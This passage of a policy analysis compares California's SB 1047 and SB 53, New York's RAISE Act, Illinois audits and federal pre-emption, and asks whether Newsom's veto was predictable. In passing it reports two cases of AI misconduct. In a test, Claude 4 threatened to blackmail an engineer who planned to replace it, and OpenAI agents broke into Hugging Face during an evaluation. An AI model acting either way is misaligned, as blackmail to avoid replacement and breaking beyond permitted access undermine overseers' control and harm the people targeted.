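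Legislators then narrowed the expanded bill in early September. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes and explains that they were meant to satisfy opponents. Legislators

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue at which a company takes on the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
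- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered;
- let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

Two of these changes went against the advice of the working group, which had emphasised independent evaluation and warned against company-size thresholds. Newsom later described the group's report as a roadmap for SB 53, which is fair for the bill's provisions on transparency and incident reports.

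The last amendments came on 5 September, a week before the Assembly vote. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the totals for SB 53 below.

| Ayes–noes | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate concurrence vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

SB 53, the redesigned bill, did better than SB 1047 in the Assembly, where it received more than the 54 votes needed to override a veto. In the Senate's final vote, it received one aye fewer than SB 1047. Californians had elected a new legislature in November 2024, so the differences reflect both changes of mind and changes in membership. SB 53 was still more controversial than an ordinary disclosure bill such as SB 942, on marking AI content, which had passed the Assembly 73 to 0.

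Newsom was also more involved this time. In 2024, Wiener had complained that the governor's office did not engage with him while SB 1047 was in the Legislature. A year later, in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". By September, a veto would have been awkward for Newsom, because he had set up the expert group whose report shaped the new bill and his staff had helped revise the text.

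### The two bills compared

The SB 53 column follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million for one model | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | None; the company must follow its own published plan |
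| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the plan must describe how the company uses outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal use | Assessment before use | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
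| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cluster customers | Identity checks | None |
| Fines | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

SB 53 is a transparency law. It requires large developers to explain how they identify and address catastrophic risks and how they protect their model weights, but it sets no standard that these measures must meet. A developer could publish a weak plan and follow it. It could also release a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous, unless its plan ruled that out.

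SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can fine a large developer that fails to publish a plan, breaks its plan or makes misleading statements about it, even if nobody has been hurt.

Anthropic had asked for almost exactly this in July 2024. SB 53 also has the 15-day reporting deadline and narrower whistleblower rules that Anthropic had wanted, and it doesn't require checks on customers of computing clusters. It lacks the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which would have made the quality of a company's plan a factor in its liability after a catastrophe. But ordinary negligence law still applies, and a victim's lawyers could presumably cite a poor plan as evidence of carelessness.

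SB 53 requires a developer that spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety plan and release summaries of its risk assessments with the model. It does not require the developer to hire an auditor or build a shutdown capability.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to report a theft of the model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer may not have to report it. Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, or about 0.7 per cent of the cost of training the model. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

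If the same developer were a new company with ample investor funding but little revenue, SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. SB 53 would require it to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The company would also have to report incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's civil penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules apply only to large developers.

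### Did the law keep the threshold that Newsom had criticised?

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, so Newsom's complaint about a "false sense of security" also applies to it. Neither bill would cover a model like DeepSeek's V3.

Opponents of SB 53 repeated Newsom's own argument, so he could not have overlooked it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill ignored small developers of powerful models. They mentioned DeepSeek and quoted the working group's warning about company-size thresholds. In their view, adding a revenue test had made the problem worse, because a start-up could now train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still escape the main duties.

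SB 53's trigger is slightly broader than SB 1047's in another way, because it has no minimum training cost. A rich company's model counts even if cheaper computing brings the cost of 10^26 operations far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

SB 53 is no more adaptable than SB 1047, which would have let state regulators revise its compute thresholds. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department may, however, propose a different kind of measure, such as one based on capabilities, which regulators could not have introduced under SB 1047.

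If size had been a decisive objection in 2024, Newsom should not have signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold as SB 1047. He could still defend signing one bill and vetoing the other. He had also complained that SB 1047 put strict standards on large models even when people used them for simple tasks, and a badly placed threshold does less damage to industry if the duties it triggers are light. The Legislature tried to avoid a false sense of security by stating in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may become dangerous and need further laws.

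In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom emphasised the expert report, the lack of national standards and the balance between innovation and safety. The California Governor's Office put the economic case in the title of *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). This fits the view that he vetoed SB 1047 mainly to protect the industry, but it also fits a preference for narrow bills.

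Newsom's signing of SB 53 weakens the theory that donors decided his veto of SB 1047. Some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a last effort against SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. But they might have fought harder if the bill had included a duty of care.

### New York repeats part of the experiment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. That version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute. It prohibited them from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

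Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with that of California's law, SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a compromise that used SB 53 as its base. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators would then pass the agreed amendments.

The New York compromise removed the prohibition on risky deployment, replaced the spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue test, and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept some rules that are stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will supervise developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

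Legislators in California and New York passed a ban on releasing models at unreasonable risk, and both governors refused to accept it. The outcomes then differed partly because a New York governor can negotiate changes after a bill has passed and sign it on the promise of amendments. Newsom did not have that option in September 2024. If he had, California might have had a transparency law a year earlier.

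### Audits return in Illinois and California

Illinois went further than either state on audits. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent auditor examine their handling of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Ten months earlier, California legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030.

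In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which lets the Government Operations Agency approve independent organisations to verify whether AI systems meet stated safety criteria. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

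The Illinois law requires audits, and the California laws are meant to create the supply of trustworthy auditors that those audits need to work. Kalkar and colleagues report that qualified evaluators are scarce and have close professional ties to the companies they evaluate. Developers have restricted what evaluators can see and given them very little time. If these problems persist, an Illinois audit in 2028 could satisfy the law and still reveal little.

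Other states have been more cautious. In May 2026, Connecticut set up a pilot in which up to five approved organisations carry out checks, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

Ball had listed audits among the pieces that legislators could consider separately, and they did so in 2026. Kohler and Klaus had predicted that audits might help develop standards of care, but it is too early to tell because the Illinois audit requirement has not started.

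### Which companies changed their position

| | SB 1047 | Later state bills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed SB 53 and supported the RAISE Act | From qualified approval to support |
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal law instead | Supported the RAISE Act | Accepted a state law |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Not among the registered opponents of SB 53 | Unclear |
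| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Backed a political group that set out to defeat Bores | None visible |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA | Opposed | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Softer opposition |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed SB 53 | None |

Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would require practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. Without a law, it argued, companies might be tempted to cut back their safety work to compete. It still preferred federal regulation but did not want to wait for it.

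OpenAI changed its position more, since it had wanted only federal rules in 2024. It supported the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Hochul had brought the law close to California's, which reduced the risk of conflicting state rules. The changes also removed the ban and the larger fines, which benefited OpenAI. Its support therefore does not show that it would have accepted the bill New York's legislators passed in June. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was backing the group opposing Bores.

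The absence of Google and Meta from the committee's list is weak evidence of their positions, because large companies can leave opposition to their trade associations. Those associations were more conciliatory than in 2024. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for his amendments and made specific requests, including 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They still wanted changes after the September amendments, so narrowing the bill had not won their support.

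The open-source controversy largely disappeared with SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and does not hold developers responsible for harm done with modified copies of their models. The trade associations still asked legislators to state that a developer's obligations end when an unrelated company substantially modifies its model. The University of California, some of whose researchers had campaigned against SB 1047, registered support for SB 53.

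### The fight over federal pre-emption

Companies that wanted to avoid state laws could also ask the federal government to override them. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, proposed in 2025, failed in Congress. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) noted that SB 53 followed this failure and contrasted with the Trump administration's light approach to regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought other states might copy the law if Congress did not override it.

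SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows California to let companies meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict. In his signing message, Newsom asked legislators to align the state's rules with any future national standard while keeping the same level of protection.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department had to challenge these laws in court, and in January it announced a task force to do so. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

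By October 2026 Congress was considering federal rules as well as pre-emption of state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would override some state laws and set up twice-yearly audits of frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, would license the auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July with support from both parties, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Neither proposal had become law.

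In 2024, preferring federal law meant in practice preferring no binding law. The 2026 proposals would require more frequent audits than SB 1047 would have. Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which predictions were right

Kohler and Klaus's recommendations came closest to what later became law. SB 53 sets the mandatory minimum of transparency they recommended, and audits followed in Illinois. Their advice may also have influenced the legislation. Anthropic described SB 53 as an application of "trust but verify", and credited the phrase to the working group that Cuéllar, the head of Kohler and Klaus's institution, had helped lead.

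Ball was right that legislators could pass parts of SB 1047 separately, but SB 53 still combined safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. It omitted SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement and checks on customers of computing clusters. That suggests the most contested parts of SB 1047 had been a bigger obstacle than the number of subjects it covered.

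The harsher bill that SB 1047's supporters had threatened did not follow in California. SB 53 was much lighter than SB 1047, and Wiener wrote it with two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Several large unions supported both bills, but SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women are not among SB 53's registered supporters. SB 53 passed without the broad alliance that Wiblin had suggested and Ball had feared. Illinois's audits are stricter than anything in SB 53, but SB 1047 would also have required audits, along with much else.

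Within a year, California had a law that regulated models by compute but was far lighter than the European Union's regulation. Zvi's two alternatives did not include this outcome. Clark's expectation of a consensus was more accurate, though trade associations never fully joined it.

Bailey's recommendations of transparency and consensus also held up, but his forecast about catastrophic risk did not. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Illinois audits and both federal proposals also focus on catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues complain that this focus leaves more common harms neglected, which is nearly the opposite of what Bailey expected.

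### A better design or a better moment?

SB 53 might have passed because Wiener changed the bill or because circumstances had changed. Governors considered bills with different designs in both years, which helps separate the two explanations.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | SB 1047: Newsom vetoed it | RAISE Act as first passed: Hochul insisted on removing the ban |
| Disclosure | SB 942 and AB 2013: Newsom signed both | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: the governors signed both |

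In both 2024 and 2025, whether a governor accepted a bill depended on its design. New circumstances were not enough for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act with its ban, and they were probably not necessary either, since Newsom had already signed disclosure bills in 2024. The comparison is limited because it includes only two governors and because the 2024 disclosure laws concerned labels on AI content and information about training data, not catastrophes.

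Circumstances had changed by September 2025. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis mentioned OpenAI's o3, which outperformed human experts on some scientific and programming tests. It also described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to replace it. Such evidence may have made catastrophic risk easier to take seriously. Trump's return to office also made a federal safety law look less likely, which strengthened the case for state action.

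The working group is harder to assign to either explanation. It supplied much of the new design, but it gave Newsom a stake in the result and let him present the law as based on expert advice. The same text might have failed if Wiener had introduced it in 2025 without the group's report or Newsom's help.

California's governor signed SB 53 and New York's signed the RAISE Act before the AI incidents of 2026, so those incidents cannot explain either law. In the most serious one, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a security evaluation. Illinois legislators had probably passed SB 315 by then, since their session normally finishes at the end of May, but the incident may have affected the bill's final approval. Kalkar and colleagues say breaches by AI agents increased demand for independent evaluation. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI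 promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 after these events, but both bills dated from early 2025, and SB 813 left evaluation voluntary. The Illinois audit requirement is the clearest sign of a change in what legislators would accept. More capable models may have caused that change, or Illinois legislators may have found audits easier to impose because far fewer of the companies that would pay for them were based there.

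## What could have been learned without the campaign

People who followed SB 1047 often draw five lessons from it: voters approve of AI safety rules, a Democratic legislature passes a Democratic author's bill, the governor has the final say because the legislature almost never overrides a veto, trade groups oppose new duties, and open-source developers object to liability. A careful observer could have drawn all five from public records in January 2024, before Wiener introduced the bill. It would have been much harder to predict from those records whether Newsom would sign it.

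### Polls from 2023

By the end of 2023, pollsters had repeatedly found that Americans leaned towards caution on AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 11,000 adults that summer and found that 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent felt more excited than concerned. In a July poll of about 1,000 voters by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 72 per cent wanted companies to slow down AI development, 8 per cent wanted them to speed it up, and 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

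Pew's result deserves more weight because Pew does not campaign for regulation, although it asked about feelings, not laws. Both samples were national, but there was little reason to expect Californians to be much less worried. An observer could therefore have predicted that most voters would approve of a safety bill if a pollster described it fairly, as the 2024 polls confirmed.

The 2023 polls could not show how voters would react to a particular bill with well-known opponents, or whether they would care about it at election time. Seven later polls on SB 1047 left the second question largely unanswered.

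### How often a Democrat's bill passes

Legislators introduced about 2,600 bills in 2023. About 40 per cent of them reached the governor that year (1,046, according to the lobbyist Micheli's *Overview of 2023 Bill Actions by Governor Newsom*, 2023). The rate was presumably higher for Democrats' bills, since Democrats held more than three quarters of the seats in each house and chaired the committees.

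Most bills that fail do so quietly. In 2024, CalMatters analysed more than a million votes that legislators had cast since 2017 and found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1 per cent of the time. The votes were already public before the analysis came out. Democrats who dislike a colleague's bill usually let a committee hold it or do not vote. In 2023, for example, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's first bill on automated decisions, AB 331, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee without a floor vote.

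The second lesson, as usually stated, is therefore too strong. A Democrat's bill almost always passes if it reaches the floor, but many never get there. In January 2024 the Appropriations committees were the most likely place for SB 1047 to fail, particularly because it would have created a new state office and cost money. Wiener was an experienced legislator whose bills often passed, so his chances were better than average. A reasonable estimate of the bill's chance of reaching Newsom would have been about 60 or 70 per cent.

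### Vetoes and overrides

Newsom's veto rate had been fairly steady, apart from one low year. The 2021 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021), and the 2022 figures come from Micheli's *Overview of 2022 Bill Actions by Governor Newsom* (2022). The 2024 row uses CalMatters' final count of vetoes, which nobody could have known in January.

| Year | Bills that reached Newsom | Vetoes | Veto rate |
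|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | About 1,200 | 189 | About 16% |

Other governors had vetoed bills both more and less often. Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed a record 35 per cent of bills in 2008, during a fight over a late budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Like Reagan, Schwarzenegger and Brown, Newsom uses veto pen* (2023). Jerry Brown vetoed 1.8 per cent in 1982. Dayen (2023) reported that governors had vetoed at least 10 per cent of bills every year since 2004 except 2021, under Newsom.

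Newsom's veto rate is slightly higher for bills that reach him at the end of a session, as SB 1047 did. On the day he vetoed it, CalMatters calculated that he had vetoed about 18 per cent of the bills he acted on after the Legislature adjourned, compared with about 16 per cent of all the bills the Legislature passed that year.

These rates cover everything from routine corrections to the largest fights of the session, so they probably understate the risk to a controversial bill. *What Bills Newsom Signed and Vetoed* (He and Alexander, 2023) described a mixed record on such fights. Newsom had approved a higher minimum wage for fast-food workers and more paid sick leave, but he gave business groups some victories by vetoing other prominent labour bills. One would have given unemployment pay to striking workers, and he rejected it because of its cost. An observer who started at 15 per cent and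 adjusted for the expected opposition might have put the chance of a veto at 25 to 50 per cent.

A large majority in the Legislature did not protect a bill from a veto. Of the 66 bills Newsom vetoed in 2021, all but ten had passed both houses with at least the two-thirds majority needed for an override. The Legislature overrode none of those vetoes, and had not overridden a governor since 1979.

That record makes it possible to put a rough number on the chance of an override. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event that has not happened for some time. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Legislature had gone 44 years, from 1980 to 2023, without an override, so the estimated chance of at least one in 2024 was

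(0 + 1) / (44 + 2) ≈ 2.2%

Newsom was vetoing about 160 bills a year. If each were equally likely to be the exception, each would have about a one in 7,000 chance. A famous bill might have had a better chance, but even a chance 100 times higher would be below 2 per cent.

Experts could also have explained the pattern. The political scientist Dan Schnur told CalMatters in October 2024 that legislators avoid overrides out of party loyalty and to protect themselves. A governor can veto the next bill of a legislator who defies him. The governor's importance is the clearest example of a lesson that could have been learned without the campaign.

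### Newsom's technology record before 2024

Newsom had made several decisions on technology bills that could have helped to predict what he would do with SB 1047.

| Date | Bill | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | AB 2273, on the design of online services that children use | Signed |
| September 2022 | AB 2269, licences for cryptocurrency businesses | Vetoed |
| September 2023 | AB 316, human operators in driverless trucks | Vetoed |
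| October 2023 | SB 362, deletion of personal data held by data brokers | Signed |
| October 2023 | AB 39, a revised version of the cryptocurrency bill | Signed |

The driverless truck bill had union support and passed both houses easily. Newsom's economic development office opposed it in August 2023, warning that the state might stifle innovation. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority to regulate these trucks. The veto was good evidence that he would reject a popular safety bill that a new industry considered a threat.

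The cryptocurrency bills are an even closer match. Newsom issued an executive order on the technology in May 2022, vetoed the first licensing bill that September and signed a revised one a year later. In his veto, he called it premature to fix a licensing system in law before the state had finished its research and the federal government had acted, and he asked for a more flexible approach that could keep up with a fast-changing technology. He made very similar points about SB 1047 in 2024, and again signed a revised bill a year later.

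But Newsom signed the children's bill and the data broker bill at the first attempt. Trade groups fought the children's bill, and one of them, NetChoice, persuaded a federal court to block it in September 2023. The advertising industry opposed the data broker bill. A forecaster who expected Newsom to sign SB 1047 could have cited both bills, along with his willingness to make California the first state to act.

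Newsom's AI order of September 2023 was just as ambiguous. It told state agencies to study the risks of generative AI, including threats to critical infrastructure, and to try out ways of using it in government. Supporters of regulation could take the order as a sign that he took the risks seriously, but it could equally mean that he wanted studies before laws, or that he preferred to handle the matter himself. When reporters asked him about SB 1047 in May 2024, he said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to KQED.

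Four first attempts, two signed and two vetoed, are too few to support a precise forecast. They do suggest that a major technology bill opposed by the industry was more likely to be vetoed than the general veto rate of 15 per cent would indicate.

### Which opponents were predictable

Opposition from trade groups was almost certain. In 2018, technology and telecommunications companies had funded a campaign against a proposed privacy ballot measure. They accepted the California Consumer Privacy Act mainly because the sponsor of the ballot measure agreed to withdraw it in return, and business groups spent the next year trying to narrow the law. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the children's bill in 2022.

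The first criticism of SB 1047 came within two weeks of its introduction, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes new technology regulation. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) made the case for leaving regulation to the federal government six months before OpenAI did. It also called part of the definition of a covered model "largely unintelligible", because the bill did not define phrases such as "similar general capability". Legislators removed that capability test in June.

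Individual developers were harder to predict. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to regulate AI. Fortune noted that many people were suspicious of his motives, but a forecaster in January 2024 could reasonably have expected OpenAI to support a moderate safety bill or stay neutral.

Open-source developers had made their concerns about AI regulation clear before SB 1047. During the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act in 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organisations asked lawmakers to limit the duties of people who publish open-source AI. France, Germany and Italy later resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral, which published the weights of its models. The agreement of December 2023 exempted open models from some duties unless they posed a "systemic risk", which the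 law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who later criticised SB 1047, had signed a statement in defence of open AI that Mozilla organised in October 2023.

Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* traces the argument over liability to the 1990s, when people sued internet services such as Prodigy and CompuServe over material their users had posted. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most such lawsuits. Technology companies had spent almost three decades under a rule that usually makes the user liable, so a bill that made AI developers answer for misuse was bound to alarm them.

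European lawmakers had already combined an open-source exemption with a compute threshold, so an observer who knew this history could have predicted both the open-source objection and the remedy. The drafters of SB 1047 could also have defined shutdown and derivative models more carefully from the start. That might not have reduced the opposition, because many critics held their position after Wiener fixed the definitions.

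### SB 294 as a cheap probe

Wiener had first tried a less demanding way to gauge opinion. On 13 September 2023 he announced SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, an "intent bill" that described what a future law should do without containing the law itself. The bill could not move through the Legislature that late in the year. In his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, he called publishing a bill's text the best way to find out what people thought of an idea. He planned to collect comments through the autumn and start moving a full bill in January.

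The outline already included much of SB 1047. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have had to test them for safety risks and tell the state how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would have assessed these disclosures and carried out further audits. Wiener also proposed strong liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on the customers of large cloud providers, and CalCompute.

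The reactions were few and mostly friendly. Wiener's announcement quoted three people:

- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which had advised on the bill, thought clear company policies on warning signs could remove most of the risk and keep "almost all of the upside".
- Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts said governments could not wait for harm before regulating advanced AI.
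- Roy Bahat, head of the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, welcomed the state's interest and wanted more public money for research along with appropriate limits.

Wiener's office selected these comments to promote the bill, so they are not a representative sample of opinion. Trade publications such as MeriTalk SLG mainly repeated Wiener's explanation of what an intent bill was for. BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023) reported the proposal the day after the announcement. BABL AI audits AI systems and would have gained business from such a law.

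The law firm Akin Gump made the most useful comment. Its *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) pointed out that Wiener had not defined "frontier" models, and mentioned a definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This was a real weakness, and Wiener's February 2024 bill only partly fixed it. The bill defined the models it covered, but with the capability test that ITIF found unintelligible.

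The industry's near-silence on SB 294 was a poor guide to how hard it would fight a bill close to passage. SB 294 was an outline that could not pass, and lobbyists, whose time is limited, had no reason to spend it on such a bill. Most start-ups became vocal only after the Senate voted on SB 1047 in May 2024.

The outline was also too general to provoke some of the strongest objections. Wiener's announcement did not mention a shutdown requirement or certification under penalty of perjury. People can object to a principle such as liability from an outline, but they need the full text to find drafting errors. An intent bill followed by several months of consultation on a complete draft would have been a better test, and would still have required far fewer resources than a legislative campaign.

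### What forecasters expected in 2024

Three websites let people forecast whether SB 1047 would become law. Traders bet real money on Polymarket and mostly play money on Manifold. Metaculus combines forecasts without any betting.

The question on all three was about the bill's fate, not its strength. For instance, Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have resolved yes if a heavily amended bill had become law, unless legislators had gutted it.

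| When in 2024 | Forecaster | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August to late September, as an average | Metaculus | About 43% |
| After the Assembly vote | Traders in general | About 50% |
| After the Assembly vote | Neel Nanda | About 20% |
| After the Assembly vote | Another trader | About 40% |
| 17 September, before Newsom's remarks | Polymarket | 46% |
| 17 September, after his remarks | Polymarket | 20% |
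| About 20 September | Manifold | 23–26% |
| About 20 September | Metaculus | 23% |

The first figure takes some working out. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier…"* (2024) drew 118 forecasters, and their combined forecast earned a "baseline score" of 19.9. On this scale a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores zero, and one who is certain and correct scores 100. If someone had given the same probability *p* to the bill's failure throughout, the score would have been

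100 × log₂(2*p*) = 19.9, so *p* ≈ 0.57

A constant forecast of a 43 per cent chance of enactment would have earned the same score as the group's forecasts. The group's forecast had dropped to 1 per cent by the end, but the question stayed open until the day after the veto, so that last figure may reflect news of the veto.

The online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* shows how traders reasoned after the Assembly vote. The person who started it asked why people put the chance of a veto so far above the base rate of about 15 per cent, when state politicians had not found the bill very controversial. Nanda, an AI researcher who had bet heavily against enactment, put the chance at about 80 per cent. He thought Newsom had little to gain by signing and would not want to anger Pelosi or the large technology companies. He added that Newsom was more exposed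 than any single legislator and had national ambitions. Nanda gave the base rate little weight because Pelosi's attack on a state bill was so unusual.

Another trader agreed with his reasons but settled on 60 per cent. He suspected that SB 1047 had more Democratic no votes than almost any other bill that reached Newsom, though he had not checked. The roll calls from the day of the Assembly vote support his suspicion. He admitted that his bet against the bill was largely an "emotional hedge" that would win him some money if the outcome disappointed him, and such bets can make prices misleading.

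The biggest change came on 17 September, when Newsom spoke at Dreamforce of a "chilling effect" on the industry. According to thezvi, the Polymarket price fell from 46 to 20 per cent that day. *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a political briefing published the next morning, still emphasised that Newsom was undecided. A few days later, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77 per cent chance of a veto, 17 per cent of a signature and 6 per cent of the bill becoming law unsigned.

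After the veto, Dean Ball claimed that the outcome had been obvious to everyone paying attention since Newsom's remarks, and that the markets had been foolish. thezvi asked why, in that case, nobody had taken the free money. With enactment priced at 20 cents, a bet against it cost about 80 cents and paid a dollar twelve days later, a 25 per cent profit. Ball's suggestion that there was too little trading has some merit. Struct, which tracks Polymarket, recorded 519 traders and $554,000 of trading over the life of the question. That is small for a financial market, but someone certain of a veto could still have made a worthwhile profit.

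The veto is weak evidence that Nanda's 80 per cent was a better forecast than the market's 54 per cent, because a veto was only about 1.5 times as likely under the first figure as under the second.

Until mid-September, then, people who had watched seven months of hearings, letters and polls considered the result close to a coin toss. The veto was foreseeable as a serious possibility, but not as the probable outcome in any strong sense. A forecaster in January had less to go on. Combining the two general base rates gives a 40 per cent chance of reaching the governor and an 85 per cent chance of a signature after that:

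0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34

That is not far below the later forecasts, but the forecaster would have expected the bill to die in committee, when in fact it passed the legislature and the governor vetoed it.

The forecasts changed in response to information about Governor Newsom. "Ultimately, it is going to come down to one person," thezvi wrote in *AI #78* in August, adding that Newsom was not revealing his intentions. Research in January could not have uncovered his decision, because he had not yet made it.

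### Interviews, drafts, message tests and forecasts

Each of the cheaper methods could have answered some questions in the autumn of 2023 and not others.

Interviews with current and former legislative staff would have been the quickest way to learn how the Capitol works. A dozen conversations could have covered the suspense file, what an abstention means, the lack of veto overrides and the governor's habit of staying out of unfinished bills. Former aides to Newsom might also have recalled why he vetoed the truck and cryptocurrency bills. But staff have reasons to be polite about an influential senator's idea, and nobody working for the governor would have promised his signature on a bill that hadn't been written.

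Circulating a complete draft in confidence would have been the best way to find mistakes. A lawyer for an open-weight developer could have noticed that the shutdown rule applied to copies held by anyone, and a start-up's lawyer could have noticed that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Both problems stayed in the public bill for months. Reviewers might still have held back their objections for a later negotiation, or leaked the draft. Opponents can also comment in confidence without spending money or political capital, so their comments would have been weak evidence of how much of either they would spend.

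A message test would have shown how much support depended on wording. Suppose a pollster had read 500 Californians the case for a safety bill and another 500 only the case against it. With support near one half, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 6 percentage points

Two of the August 2024 polls differed by 37 points, and even a small experiment with two groups of respondents would easily have detected a gap that large. A third group could have heard both sides. No such experiment could have shown whether public support would influence legislators, who also have to deal with donors, colleagues and party leaders.

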